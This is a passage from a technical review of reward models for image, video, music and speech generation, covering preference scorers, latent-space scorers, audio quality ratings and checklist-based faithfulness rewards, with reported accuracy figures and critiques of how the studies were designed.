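This raised accuracy on motion from 72.4% to 74.7%, but accuracy on visual quality fell slightly, from 76.3% to 75.7%. The main benefit is that a clip gets the same visual score whatever the prompt. The drawback is that the visual score can't account for prompts that ask for something normally counted as a fault, such as grainy security footage or jerky stop-motion.

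VideoReward also uses the version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. This made little difference on pairs with a clear winner. When the test included ties, accuracy rose from 52.3% to 60.5% for visual quality and from 59.4% to 64.6% for motion, but by only half a point for agreement with the prompt.

On its own benchmark of 26,500 pairs from newer generators, VideoReward predicted people's overall preference 73.6% of the time, excluding ties. VideoScore, an earlier scorer, was right 50.2% of the time, no better than guessing. On two-second clips from older generators, VideoReward and VideoScore were almost level, at 72.9% and 71.7%. VideoScore's labels had become outdated, and VideoReward's may now be outdated too.

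Separate scores let developers choose how much each quality should count. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this without retraining the generator. At each sampling step they adjusted the predicted velocity v in the direction that would raise a weighted sum of the three scores:

adjusted v = v − w · t/(1 − t) · ∇r

Here ∇r is the gradient of the weighted reward with respect to the noisy video, and w sets the strength of the adjustment. With all the weight on the prompt, the adjusted videos matched the prompt better than the originals in 70% of cases. When visual quality and motion shared the weight equally, the adjusted videos won 86% of comparisons on visual quality and 93% on motion, but only 27% on the prompt. VideoReward judged these comparisons, so they show that changing the weights works but not that people would like the results.

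ByteDance went further and used separate models. *Seedance 1.0* (2025), the company's report on its video generator, describes three:

- The foundational reward model covers agreement with the prompt and structural stability, such as whether bodies and objects keep their shape. It uses a general model that reads images and text.
- The motion reward model penalises artifacts and rewards large, lively movement. The second part matters because a nearly still video has few motion faults.
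- The aesthetic reward model scores keyframes, individual frames chosen to represent the clip.

ByteDance chose the third design because, in its view, a video's beauty comes mainly from its keyframes. Scoring only keyframes let the company adapt the aesthetic scorer from its Seedream image generators, and it takes less compute than processing a whole clip. But a model that scores frames separately cannot detect flicker or judge camera movement, so the motion model has to assess everything that happens between keyframes. *Seedance 1.0* shows all the rewards rising during training but gives no accuracy figures for the three models, so it is hard to tell how much splitting the scoring among them helps.

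### Scoring without decoding

All these scorers work on pixels, so every latent must go through the decoder and then through a second network that converts the pixels back into features. The generator already computes features while it removes noise, and several groups have used these instead.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, turned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an image generator with about 8 billion parameters, into a scorer. The steps are:

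1. Take the latent of a finished image and add a very small amount of noise (0.5%), because the network learned from noisy latents.
2. Run the latent and the prompt through the generator's network once.
3. Collect the image features at four of its 38 layers, and average each set over all positions in the image.
4. Join the four averages and pass them to a small network that outputs one score.

They trained the scorer on the same mixture of preference pairs as HPSv3, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

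DiT-Reward is faster than HPSv3 only when it can skip the decoder and score latents directly. On one GPU, DiT-Reward took 54 milliseconds to score a latent, while HPSv3 took 89 milliseconds to score a decoded image. When DiT-Reward was given pixels, it had to convert them back into a latent first, and it took 154 milliseconds and used much more memory. It is therefore useful mainly for generators that share its latent space.

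DiT-Reward and HPSv3 are roughly equal in accuracy. Yang and colleagues report that DiT-Reward beat HPSv3 on all four test sets, but by less than one point on three of them. On the fourth, Pick-a-Pic, they measured 66.7% for DiT-Reward and 65.1% for HPSv3. Ma and colleagues had reported 72.8% for HPSv3 on that set, which would put it ahead of DiT-Reward.

The scorers differed more when Yang and colleagues used them to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Two AI judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, rated the images at 18 stages of training. GPT-5's average rating out of 10 was 7.41 with DiT-Reward and 7.18 with HPSv3, compared with 7.29 before this training, so by GPT-5's ratings, HPSv3 made the images slightly worse on average. The gap between the two scorers was larger in Gemini's ratings. DiT-Reward did better on visual quality, realism and detail, while HPSv3 did slightly better on matching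 the prompt.

A scorer that works on latents can also score an output before it is finished. Liu and colleagues needed this to make adjustments during sampling, so they trained a small scorer on noisy latents, reusing some early layers of their video generator. When they used its motion score to steer the generator, the new videos beat the originals on motion 74.6% of the time. With a scorer trained only on clean latents, the figure was 38.6%, which is worse than no steering.

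Wu, Po and colleagues (2026), in *Through the PRISM*, developed this idea into a video scorer, PRISM. It uses only the first 12 blocks of the generator's network, which stay frozen. A small added network learns which parts of the video's features matter and combines them into a score. PRISM has 21.8 million trainable parameters, compared with about 8 billion in total for UnifiedReward, one of the pixel-based scorers they compared it with. During training, both videos in a pair receive noise at the same randomly chosen level, and PRISM learns to predict which people preferred.

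The table shows percentage accuracy, excluding ties, on the benchmark from Liu and colleagues. PRISM here uses features from Wan2.1-14B, an open video generator. Timestep 0 is a clean video, and timestep 989 is almost pure noise.

| Timestep | PRISM | UnifiedReward | VideoReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 72.4 |
| 99 | 76.8 | 75.8 | 67.8 |
| 299 | 76.4 | 63.7 | 59.9 |
| 499 | 75.8 | 53.0 | 51.9 |
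| 899 | 72.6 | 50.2 | 51.8 |
| 989 | 60.4 | 49.9 | 50.6 |

PRISM leads at every level of noise, but UnifiedReward is better on clean videos. PRISM does slightly worse on clean videos than on lightly noised ones, probably for the same reason that DiT-Reward adds a little noise to its inputs.

The comparison at high noise puts the pixel-based scorers at a disadvantage, because the decoded video they scored looked like static. A generator can estimate the clean video from any noisy stage, and those estimates would have been recognisable. Wu, Po and colleagues left them out because each estimate requires another pass through the generator.

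On a second benchmark, PRISM led at every stage, including on clean videos. The benchmark came from the same labelling project as PRISM's training data, which presumably helped. The researchers also kept a pair only if the annotators' votes favoured the same video on visual quality, motion and match to the prompt, so the benchmark leaves out the hard cases, in which one video looks better and the other moves better.

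PRISM's practical use is best-of-N sampling with early elimination. Suppose a generator takes 50 steps per video and a user wants the best of five. With a pixel-based scorer, the generator must finish all five videos, which takes 250 steps and five decodings. If PRISM scores the candidates after step 10 and the generator finishes only the best one, the total is 90 steps (10 for each of the five candidates and 40 more for the winner) and one decoding.

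Wu, Po and colleagues tested this on VBench, an automatic video benchmark scored out of 100. With the generator CogVideoX-2B, choosing with PRISM after step 10 raised the score by 0.89 points, and choosing among finished videos with VideoReward raised it by 0.82. A random choice should make no difference on average but appeared to raise the score by 0.28, so the 0.07-point gap between PRISM and VideoReward is well within the noise. On the newer Wan2.1-1.3B, the largest gain was 1.10 points with PRISM, compared with 0.57 for the best pixel-based scorer. The researchers also noticed that the pixel-based scorers tended to select nearly motionless clips.

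The evidence that PRISM saves computation is stronger than the evidence that it improves videos. It matched or slightly exceeded the best pixel-based scorer on each generator with a quarter to a third of the computation. Choosing after the first step cut the time by up to a factor of ten, but on CogVideoX-2B the result was no better than a random choice.

DiT-Reward and PRISM differ on whether to retrain the generator's network. Retraining it improved DiT-Reward on all four test sets, by 5 to 10 points. With PRISM, it added half a point on the project's own benchmark but cut accuracy on the other from 72.9% to 63.2%. The amount of data is a likely reason. Yang and colleagues trained DiT-Reward on a mixture that held about 1.5 million pairs in its original form and included samples from all the collections they tested on. PRISM had about 26,000 pairs, which a large network can fit too closely.

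### Do larger scorers and written reasoning help?

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance ran the most thorough test of scorer size in *RewardDance*, training scorers with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 26 billion parameters. Each scorer is given two images and asked whether the second is better than the first, and the probability it assigns to "yes" is the reward. The researchers then trained generators against each scorer, and people checked whether the images showed what the prompts described.

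The score of Seedream 3.0, ByteDance's own image generator, rose steadily with the size of the scorer, from 74.1 out of 100 before training to 74.9 with the smallest scorer and 84.8 with the largest. FLUX.1-dev, an open generator, gained less from larger scorers. Its score rose from 67.0 to 72.4 with the 2-billion-parameter scorer and to only 73.6 with the largest. For video, Wu, Gao and colleagues measured how often people judged the trained generator's output better than the original's, minus how often they judged it worse. This margin grew from 28% of comparisons with the smallest scorer to 49% with the largest.

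These results mainly concern agreement with the prompt. Wu, Gao and colleagues leave scorers for motion and aesthetics to future work, so their study does not show that using a larger scorer helps as much when judging looks. HPSv3 and DiT-Reward offer some evidence that it does, because both predicted general preferences more accurately with a larger network.

A scorer's accuracy does not reliably predict how well it trains a generator. On held-out pairs from ByteDance's own data, the 4-billion-parameter scorer was less accurate than the 2-billion-parameter one (65.4% against 69.4%), but it produced a better version of Seedream (79.5 against 75.3). Accuracy on pairs from outside collections was a better predictor.

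Training a scorer on written reasoning also seems to help. Wu, Gao and colleagues trained one on explanations written by a stronger model, such as a note that the prompt asked for a dog with white ears and the first image shows black ones. Seedream's score rose from 81.6 to 83.6. When scoring images, the researchers read the probability of "yes" before the scorer had written any explanation, so the improvement must come from what it learned during training. Scoring is also much faster without a written explanation for every image.

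Su and colleagues tested visual reasoning, which here doesn't involve written explanations. They showed scorers one picture with two captions that differed in a count, a position or the arrangement of objects, and checked which caption scored higher. On Winoground, a composition test, HPSv3 was right 66.9% of the time, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model with no preference training, reached 83.4%. Su and colleagues say HPSv3 was made from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Ma and colleagues name the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B, so part of the gap may come from differences between the two Qwen versions. Visual reasoning also got worse when Su and colleagues trained a smaller model on preferences themselves, which supports their conclusion that preference training causes the decline.

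Their explanation is that ordinary preference pairs allow a shortcut. The preferred image often looks better as well as matching the prompt better, so a scorer can predict the label from looks alone. The remedy was to add pairs with one image and two captions. If the score is the sum of a part that depends only on the image and a part that depends on the match, the first part cancels:

r(image, right caption) − r(image, wrong caption) = match(right caption) − match(wrong caption)

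The scorer can then reduce its loss only by checking the caption against the picture. A scorer can also be improved without making it larger. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 157,000 pairs, about a quarter of them of this new kind, almost equalled HPSv3 at predicting preferences on the ImageReward test set (66.3% against 66.8%) and was much better at visual reasoning.

The studies also compared reading the score from the word "yes" with reading it from an added output layer. Su and colleagues found that using "yes" preserved most of the model's visual reasoning but lowered its accuracy on preferences by about 2 points. Wu, Gao and colleagues found that using "yes" improved the generator's agreement with prompts by 0.3 to 0.8 points. These results are compatible because agreement with a prompt depends more on visual reasoning than general preference does.

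### Whose taste do the scores reflect?

A scorer trained on people's choices reflects their taste and can add other biases. Ma and colleagues found that the LAION predictor strongly favoured oil paintings, so they trained a replacement. They also noticed that some subjects, such as product photographs, get lower aesthetic scores as a group. Because a single cut-off would have removed most of these images, they took the top 10% within each category.

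Ma and colleagues report that 89% of the people who labelled HPDv3 were between 18 and 40 and 56% were women, with occupations including students, artists, teachers and engineers. They describe the result as capturing the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". We can't tell from this profile whether older people, or people in another country, would make the same choices. The instructions told annotators to consider detail, artistry and aesthetics as well as the match with the prompt. The experts who judged Chinese paintings for Zhao and colleagues also rated brush technique, which the HPDv3 instructions do not mention.

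Style can also override the prompt. Su and colleagues observed that a generator trained with HPSv3 drifted towards photorealistic, conventionally attractive faces. When asked for a flat vector logo on a white background, it produced a realistic portrait on a black one. They don't report how often such failures happened.

Such preferences can come from the reward model as well as the annotators. DiT-Reward and HPSv3 learned from the same mixture of pairs, yet Yang and colleagues found that they pushed the same generator towards different styles. Long training with HPSv3 led to strong contrast and saturated colours, while DiT-Reward tended to produce muted colours and unrequested faces. The difference therefore probably comes from the networks and their earlier training, so collecting labels from a wider range of people would not remove this part of the bias.

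## How is the quality of speech, music and sound effects scored?

Scorers for sound cover several qualities, because a recording can do well on one and badly on another. They cover technical quality, enjoyment, the match to the description and, for speech and singing, whether the words are right. A recording can be free of hiss but dull, for example, or it can sound excellent but skip a line of the lyrics or feature a piano when the prompt asked for a guitar. Some scorers also measure complexity, meaning how many sounds are mixed together, though a high value is neither good nor bad in itself.

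### Four scores for any recording

Many studies use a scorer from Meta that handles speech, music and sound effects alike. Tjandra, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics*, argue that a single quality rating is ambiguous, because some people rate the recording and others rate what they like. They asked for four ratings from 1 to 10:

- Production quality covers only the technical side: clear sound without hiss or distortion, natural changes in volume, balanced bass and treble, and well-placed sounds in stereo.
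- Production complexity depends on the number of components. A solo piano is simple, while a symphony or a podcast with speech, music and effects is complex.
- Content enjoyment is personal, and includes emotional impact, skill, originality and the rater's own taste.
- Content usefulness is how likely raters would be to use the clip if they made videos for YouTube or Instagram.

Raters received dozens of example clips with suggested scores. They qualified only if their ratings of production quality and complexity correlated above 0.7 with experts' ratings of the same clips. Taste in music did not affect who qualified, because these two scores are the more objective of the four, according to *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (2025), which describes a competition based on the same scores.

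The 158 raters who qualified scored about 97,000 clips, or 500 hours of audio, and each clip received three ratings. Tjandra and colleagues equalised the clips' loudness and shuffled speech, music and sound effects together so that a score of 8 for a voice would mean roughly the same as an 8 for a song.

The scorer passes each clip through a 12-layer network based on WavLM, a speech model. It averages the features over layers and time, and small networks convert the result into four ratings. Training reduces the squared and absolute differences between these ratings and people's ratings.

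The scorer simplifies its input by converting every clip to a single channel with 16,000 samples per second. This removes the stereo image and all frequencies above 8,000 Hz, although the raters were told to consider stereo placement and treble. The scorer also splits long recordings into 10-second pieces and averages their scores, so the final score cannot reflect whether a song develops or just repeats itself.

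On natural recordings, the predicted production quality correlated with people's ratings at 0.89 for both speech and music, and at 0.73 for sound effects. For enjoyment, the correlations were 0.86 for speech, 0.75 for music and 0.76 for sound effects. On a set of 500 music clips, 400 of them generated, the correlations were only 0.59 for production quality and 0.66 for enjoyment. Tjandra and colleagues suspect this is because they trained the scorer without any generated audio. A reward model scores only generated audio, so the lower figures are the relevant ones. *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* addressed this gap with a task that used natural recordings for training and synthetic ones for testing.

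For speech, three of the four scores are nearly interchangeable. The usefulness predictor correlated with people's ratings of production quality (0.90) about as well as the production quality predictor did (0.89). The fourth score, predicted complexity, correlated negatively with those ratings, presumably because extra sounds behind a voice are usually noise.

### Does the sound match the description?

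None of the four scores takes the prompt into account. The usual measure of the match is CLAP, the audio counterpart of CLIP. CLAP has one network for sound and one for text, trained so that a recording and its caption produce similar vectors. If a is the vector for the sound and t the vector for the prompt, the CLAP score is the cosine of the angle between them:

CLAP score = (a · t) / (‖a‖ ‖t‖)

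The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

CLAP is a weak measure of quality. *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of only 0.19 between CLAP scores and people's ratings of generated music. CLAP is also an imperfect measure of how well audio matches its prompt. Ma, Xia and colleagues compared its scores with people's choices of which of two music clips followed the instructions better. The standard version of CLAP matched those choices 62% of the time, and a version specialised for music 70%. On a different set of clips, the specialised version did worse than the standard one. Neither version checks whether a singer follows the lyrics.

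Developers have still used CLAP as the only reward. Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *MR-FLOWDPO* that Tango 2 and TangoFlux, two systems that generate sound from text, were trained with a text-match score alone. Such a reward does not penalise a muffled dog bark as long as the bark is recognisable. When Ziv and colleagues trained a music generator on CLAP alone, its CLAP score rose from 0.33 to 0.38, but its rhythm became less steady. The standard deviation of the tempo, estimated in successive windows of about three seconds, rose from 7.8 to 8.4 beats per minute.

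### Learning from preferences between songs

Ma, Xia and colleagues trained a music scorer, CMI-RM, that accepts lyrics and a reference recording as well as a text prompt. It gives one score for musicality and another for following the instructions. The CMI-Pref dataset has only about 4,000 human-labelled pairs, so they first trained the scorer on labels from Qwen3-Omni, a general model from Alibaba that can process sound.

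Qwen3-Omni judged 129,545 pairs of clips twice, once in each order. It tended to favour the second clip. The same set of clips won 52% of the musicality comparisons when they came first and 59% when they came second. The researchers dropped the pairs whose verdict changed with the order, which left about 110,000.

In a separate check, Qwen3-Omni gave the same answer on musicality 94% of the time when retested, but agreed with people only 60% of the time. CMI-RM, trained on the AI labels alone, agreed with people 71% of the time, more often than the model that labelled its data. One plausible reason is that some of the labelling errors were random and cancelled out over so many pairs.

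The AI labels were most useful when the researchers treated them as uncertain. They trained CMI-RM to give the labelled winner a 90% chance of being better, instead of 100%. After further training on human labels, its accuracy on musicality was 77.8%, compared with 75.2% without this adjustment and 75.0% with no AI labels. About 64,000 AI labels worked as well as the full 110,000.

### Are human pairs enough?

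In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a music scorer could be trained without AI labels. They trained TuneJury on 17,554 pairs from four public collections of human judgments. One collection, SongEval, contained ratings by professional musicians, so they paired songs whose average ratings differed by at least half a point. TuneJury combines features from CLAP and from MERT, a network trained on music, and returns a single score.

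The table shows the percentage of cases in which each scorer agreed with people's choices. SongEval-RM is an earlier scorer trained on the SongEval ratings. The CMI-Pref column covers musicality only.

| Scorer | Labels used in training | CMI-Pref | Music Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobox production quality | Human ratings | 73.8 | 67.5 |
| SongEval-RM | Human ratings | 72.4 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None for this task | 70.0 | 69.8 |
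| CMI-RM | AI labels only | 70.8 | 64.3 |
| CMI-RM | AI and human labels | 78.2 | 73.4 |
| TuneJury | Human labels only | 71.4 | 71.9 |

CMI-RM has an advantage on CMI-Pref because it trained on other pairs from that collection. TuneJury likewise trained on other votes from Music Arena, where it came within 1.5 points of CMI-RM without using any AI labels.

The choice of audio network also matters. Kim and colleagues trained two versions on the same pairs, none of them from Music Arena. Replacing CLAP and MERT with MuQ-MuLan, the network inside CMI-RM, raised accuracy from 73.8% to 76.8% on CMI-Pref and from 69.1% to 70.0% on Music Arena. The gain on CMI-Pref is about as large as CMI-RM's gain from AI labels. Human pairs therefore seem nearly enough, at least with 17,500 of them. CMI-Pref also leaves little room for improvement, since people who rejudged its test pairs agreed with the original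 musicality labels only 75% of the time.

Both studies suggest that overall votes on music depend mainly on how it sounds. When Ma, Xia and colleagues used CMI-RM's two scores to predict Music Arena votes, the best-fitting formula gave musicality about six times the weight of following the instructions. TuneJury's score correlated at 0.61 with musicality ratings but only 0.25 with ratings of the match to the text. The prompt can still affect what sounds good. Hiss, for example, may be a fault in a pop song but part of the style in lo-fi. Removing the prompt and other inputs from CMI-RM lowered its accuracy on musicality from 75.6% to 70.2%.

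Scorers also need to process enough of the song. On Music Arena songs of one to two minutes, CMI-RM's accuracy fell from 81% to 64% when the model received only the first 10 seconds. On CMI-Pref songs of that length, accuracy fell only from 90% to 88%, perhaps because the annotators often stopped listening early.

New generators are a further problem. TuneJury's training votes ended in January 2026, and its agreement with votes from February and March was only about 54%. Kim and colleagues corrected for this by adding a constant b for each generator:

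P(A beats B) = σ((s(A) + b(A's generator)) − (s(B) + b(B's generator)))

Here s is TuneJury's score. About 100 new pairs were enough to estimate the constants and recover around 5 points of agreement. The constants cancel when both clips come from the same generator, so the correction helps rank generators but doesn't help with best-of-N or GRPO.

### What happens when generators are optimised for these scores?

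Kim and colleagues used TuneJury's gradient to improve the random noise a generator starts from, without changing the generator. They did this with two open generators and checked the results with two secondary measures, the CLAP score and a statistical distance from a reference collection of human-made music.

TangoFlux's TuneJury score rose from −0.98 to 0.58. Its distance from the reference music fell by about half, from 4.26 to 2.05, and its CLAP score rose from 0.150 to 0.193. Stable Audio Open Small started with a higher TuneJury score, 0.16, which rose to 0.40. But its distance from the reference music grew from 1.07 to 1.57, and its CLAP score fell from 0.196 to 0.189. Kim and colleagues interpret this as the generator exploiting the reward.

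The evidence for that is limited because the test of Stable Audio Open Small used only 30 prompts and no listeners judged either generator. The other measures also rely on CLAP and MERT, the networks that supply TuneJury's features, so they aren't independent of the reward.

Ziv and colleagues' results show that moving away from reference music doesn't always make the output worse. They trained generators with DPO on pairs built from three automatic scorers (CLAP, Audiobox production quality and a new score for musical consistency). The consistency score uses HuBERT, a network that learns to fill in hidden stretches of audio, retrained on music. It is high when each moment of a clip clearly resembles one of 1,024 typical sound patterns. Silence and noise can also score highly, so the researchers set an upper limit on the score.

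They generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 prompts. Two clips formed a pair only if one scored higher than the other on all three scores. Its lead also had to be among the largest 5% on one score and above the median on the other two.

To compare these pairs with human labels, Ziv and colleagues had people label 32,000 pairs, then built 32,000 automatic pairs from the same clips. They also trained a version on 90,000 automatic pairs from a larger pool. FAD, the audio version of FID, measures distance from real music, so lower is better, while higher is better for the other measures.

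| Training pairs | Production quality | Enjoyment | CLAP | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 7.58 | 6.90 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| 32,000 human | 7.80 | 7.21 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 32,000 automatic | 7.90 | 7.11 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90,000 automatic | 8.08 | 7.31 | 0.38 | 1.23 |

Ziv and colleagues conclude that human labels brought no improvement over automatic ones. But all four measures are automatic, and listeners did not compare these versions. Production quality and CLAP also helped to choose the automatic pairs, so scores on those two measures are biased towards that method. With 32,000 pairs each, human labels did slightly better on the other two measures, enjoyment and FAD. Automatic pairs can therefore raise automatic scores without human labelling, but this comparison doesn't show which labels produce music that people prefer.

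When listeners judged the final models, they preferred the smaller one to its original version by a net 25 percentage points (wins minus losses), with a margin of error of 12 points. Yet the smaller model's FAD had risen from 2.70 to 6.47 on the benchmark that supplied the test's prompts. Listeners preferred music that was statistically further from the reference collection, and the same could be true of Stable Audio Open Small.

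Adding the consistency score to the other two made the rhythm steadier, cutting variation in tempo from 8.1 to 6.0 beats per minute. Replacing it with Audiobox enjoyment raised the variation to 8.2, above the original generator's 7.8, even though predicted enjoyment went up.

Bai and colleagues trained a music scorer on only 2,301 ratings of 1,676 generated clips, from 63 people, and then trained a generator to produce clips that it scored highly. The new version scored higher than the original on 85% of prompts. Listeners preferred it in only 60% of comparisons, which is still a clear improvement. They also trained a version without ratings, rewarding it for clips whose features resembled those of a collection of licensed music. Listeners preferred this version to the original 61% of the time, so the ratings gave no measurable advantage. The test used five-second excerpts, which are too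 short to reveal much about a song's structure.

### Are the words right?

Speech and singing allow a more objective reward, because the intended words are known. A speech recogniser transcribes the output, and a program compares the transcript with the script or lyrics:

error rate = (wrong + missing + extra units) / units in the intended text

The units can be words or phonemes, the individual sounds of a language. If a song should contain 200 phonemes and the singer gets 10 wrong, leaves out 6 and adds 4, the error rate is 10%.

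*Towards Hallucination-Free Music* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train LeVo, an open song generator. LeVo sometimes repeated lines, sang phrases from the reference recording or stopped before the end of the lyrics. The reward was 1 minus the phoneme error rate. The researchers compared phonemes because recognisers often choose the wrong Chinese character for a sung syllable even when the sound is right.

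DPO needs pairs of songs, and the error rate alone was a poor guide for choosing them because it depends on song length. A missing line barely affects the rate in a long song, but any listener would notice it. Human checks of 360 songs were used to design better rules. For example, two songs form a pair if one has over 40 more wrong phonemes than the other. A song also counts as faulty if it omits more than 10 phonemes within any stretch of 15.

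DPO reduced the phoneme error rate by 7.4%, GRPO by 4.7%, and PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, by 4.9%. For GRPO and PPO, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the error rate from the generated song.

Correct words are only a small part of what people want from a song. Ma, Xia and colleagues tested a rule that always chose the song with fewer transcription errors. It matched people's preferences 60% of the time, compared with 76% for the reward model CMI-RM.

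The same limitation applies to speech, where a flat reading and an expressive one get the same reward if the recogniser transcribes both correctly. A generator trained only on this reward could therefore drift towards slow, even, carefully pronounced speech without losing reward. Adding a reward for naturalness should help. Audiobox enjoyment is one candidate, because it had a correlation of 0.78 with listeners' ratings on a test set of natural and synthetic English speech. Kim and colleagues also mention SpeechJudge, a 2026 project on judging how natural speech sounds.

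The opposite risk with production quality is that the sound will be too clean. Like VideoReward's visual score, this score does not depend on the prompt, so a convincing phone call or old radio broadcast will probably score low because of the hiss and noise that the user asked for. Ziv and colleagues' listener test could not have revealed this problem because they had removed the prompts that mentioned low-quality audio.

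## How can a reward check that an image or video is accurate?

A picture can be inaccurate because it doesn't match the prompt or because it gets a fact wrong. A picture of only a cat doesn't match a prompt for a cat beside a red chair. A picture of a station clock at half past four is factually wrong if the hour hand points straight at the 4, because it should be halfway to the 5. Other factual errors include a laboratory still whose condenser isn't connected to the flask and a Napoleonic soldier in camouflage. Few people would think to mention such details in a prompt.

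Faithfulness to the prompt is easier to reward than factual accuracy, because the prompt lists what the picture should contain. Checking factual accuracy requires a source other than the prompt.

### Splitting the prompt into questions

The usual way to check faithfulness is to turn the prompt into a list of yes/no questions. TIFA, a test from 2023, introduced such checklists for images, and Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), from the same year, recorded which questions depend on others. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, turned this kind of checklist into a training reward. It works as follows:

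1. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, splits the prompt into questions about one visible detail each and notes which questions depend on which. This happens once per prompt, before training.
2. An AI judge, Qwen3.5-27B, looks at the generated image and answers the questions.
3. If the answer to a question is no, every question that depends on it also counts as no.
4. The reward is the share of questions with the answer yes.

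Suppose the prompt is "two brown dogs pulling a red sledge past a sign that reads NORTH". The generator draws two brown dogs in red harnesses running past the correct sign, but leaves out the sledge.

| | Question | Depends on | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are there any dogs? | – | Yes |
| 2 | Are there exactly two dogs? | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | Are the dogs brown? | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | Is there a sledge? | – | No |
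| 5 | Is the sledge red? | 4 | No |
| 6 | Are the dogs pulling the sledge? | 1, 4 | No |
| 7 | Is there a sign? | – | Yes |
| 8 | Does the sign read "NORTH"? | 7 | Yes |

The reward is 5/8, or 0.625. Without the dependencies, the judge might answer yes to question 5 because of the red harnesses, which would raise the reward to 0.75. The dependencies also give more weight to the main objects, so a missing sledge loses three points here, while a blue sledge would lose only one.

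In Ban and colleagues' tests, both the dependencies and the tailored questions helped. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without the dependencies, an AI judge preferred its images to those of the full method 45.8% of the time. When they used the same 15 general questions for every prompt, the judge preferred the images about 46.6% of the time. These differences, measured on 1,000 prompts, are small, but both favor the full method.

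A simpler reward would be 1 if the image meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-C1*, worked out how much information this loses. If p is the share of images that meet every requirement, and q₀ to q_K are the shares that meet exactly 0 to K of them, then for two random images that differ in the number met:

P(pass/fail reward ranks them correctly) = 2p(1 − p) / (1 − (q₀² + q₁² + … + q_K²))

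Suppose 10% of the images are perfect, 45% have one fault and 45% have three. The formula gives 0.18/0.585, so the pass/fail reward correctly ranks only 31% of the pairs whose images have different numbers of faults. It treats the rest as ties because both images fail. The share of yes answers ranks every pair correctly, but only because the calculation defines quality as the number of requirements met and assumes that the judge makes no mistakes.

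### How reliable are the answers?

Judges make mistakes. Ban and colleagues had a person answer 1,810 questions about 100 images and compared the answers with those of several AI judges. Gemini 3 Flash was right 93.0% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 91.9%. These figures make the judges look somewhat better than they are, because the correct answer was yes for 70% of the questions, so a judge that always said yes would have scored 70%. The two judges recognised 81% to 85% of the faults, while Qwen3-VL-32B, a weaker judge, recognised only 49%.

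With about 18 questions per prompt, an error rate of 8% means one or two wrong answers per image. One wrong answer can cause more when other questions depend on it. If the judge in the example overlooks the dogs, questions 2, 3 and 6 also count as no. In Ban and colleagues' training set, one question had 52 others depending on it.

The language model can also split the prompt badly. It might leave out a requirement, ask about something the image cannot show, or turn "a street without cars" into a question about whether there are cars. Ban and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-5.4, write new questions for 310 difficult prompts. The ranking of 11 image generators by average score barely changed (the correlation was 0.991), but for individual prompts the correlation between the two sets of scores averaged only 0.67. Averaging over many prompts hides these disagreements in a benchmark,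 but they affect GRPO more because it compares images made from a single prompt. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* used 182,000 questions of this kind and reports that nobody checked them by hand.

AI judges can also favour a typical image over a correct one. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tested this with pairs of images, each pair for a deliberately general prompt. One prompt describes an animal by a pond with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. A scorer is right if it gives the correct image the higher score. The table shows the percentage of pairs that people and automatic scorers got right. The "people" column contains pairs based on social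 stereotypes.

| | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91 | 86 | 82 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 51 | 54 |
| VQAScore (probability of "yes" to one question) | 51 | 47 | 55 |
| ImageReward | 52 | 48 | 62 |
| PickScore | 32 | 34 | 31 |
| CLIPScore | 25 | 28 | 32 |

GPT-5 did little better than chance, although it was told to judge only whether the image was correct. PickScore and CLIPScore did much worse than chance, so they tended to give the typical image the higher score. Ties counted as failures, which may explain some of GPT-5's errors if it often gave both images the same score.

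None of these scorers answered a separate question for each detail. A checklist of such questions should reduce the bias, because "Is there exactly one branch?" has the same answer whether the animal is a cat or a cockroach, but Roy and colleagues did not test one. They did train their own scorer on such image pairs, and it chose the correct image 91–98% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the correct image always showed the less typical subject, so a scorer could do well by learning to prefer cockroaches to cats.

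### Do the questions make generators more faithful?

Ban and colleagues tested image generators on 310 long prompts collected from Arena, a site where people vote between images from competing generators. The prompts averaged about 430 words and 30 questions each. In June 2026, the best of 11 commercial systems, Gemini 3 Pro Image, met 85.5% of the requirements, and the worst, Ideogram 3, met 52.3%. The same systems all scored between 89% and 97% on DPG-Bench, an older test with shorter prompts.

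A model's popularity did not reliably predict its faithfulness. Recraft V4 ranked 29th in Arena's public votes but fourth on this test, meeting 78.7% of the requirements. HunyuanImage 3.0 ranked 15th in the votes but met only 60.9%. This fits the earlier finding that preference scorers often reward looks more than agreement with the prompt.

Training on the checklist questions helps generators meet more of a prompt's requirements. Ban and colleagues trained two open generators on the checklist reward together with PickScore, which they added to protect the images' appeal. The share of requirements met on the difficult prompts rose from 32.8% to 40.5% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 44.6% to 52.9% for FLUX.1-dev. Training on PickScore alone raised it only to 35.3% and 46.3%, so most of the improvement came from the checklist. Qwen3.5-27B supplied the reward and Gemini 3 Flash scored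 the tests, so the generators were not simply learning the quirks of the judge that tested them.

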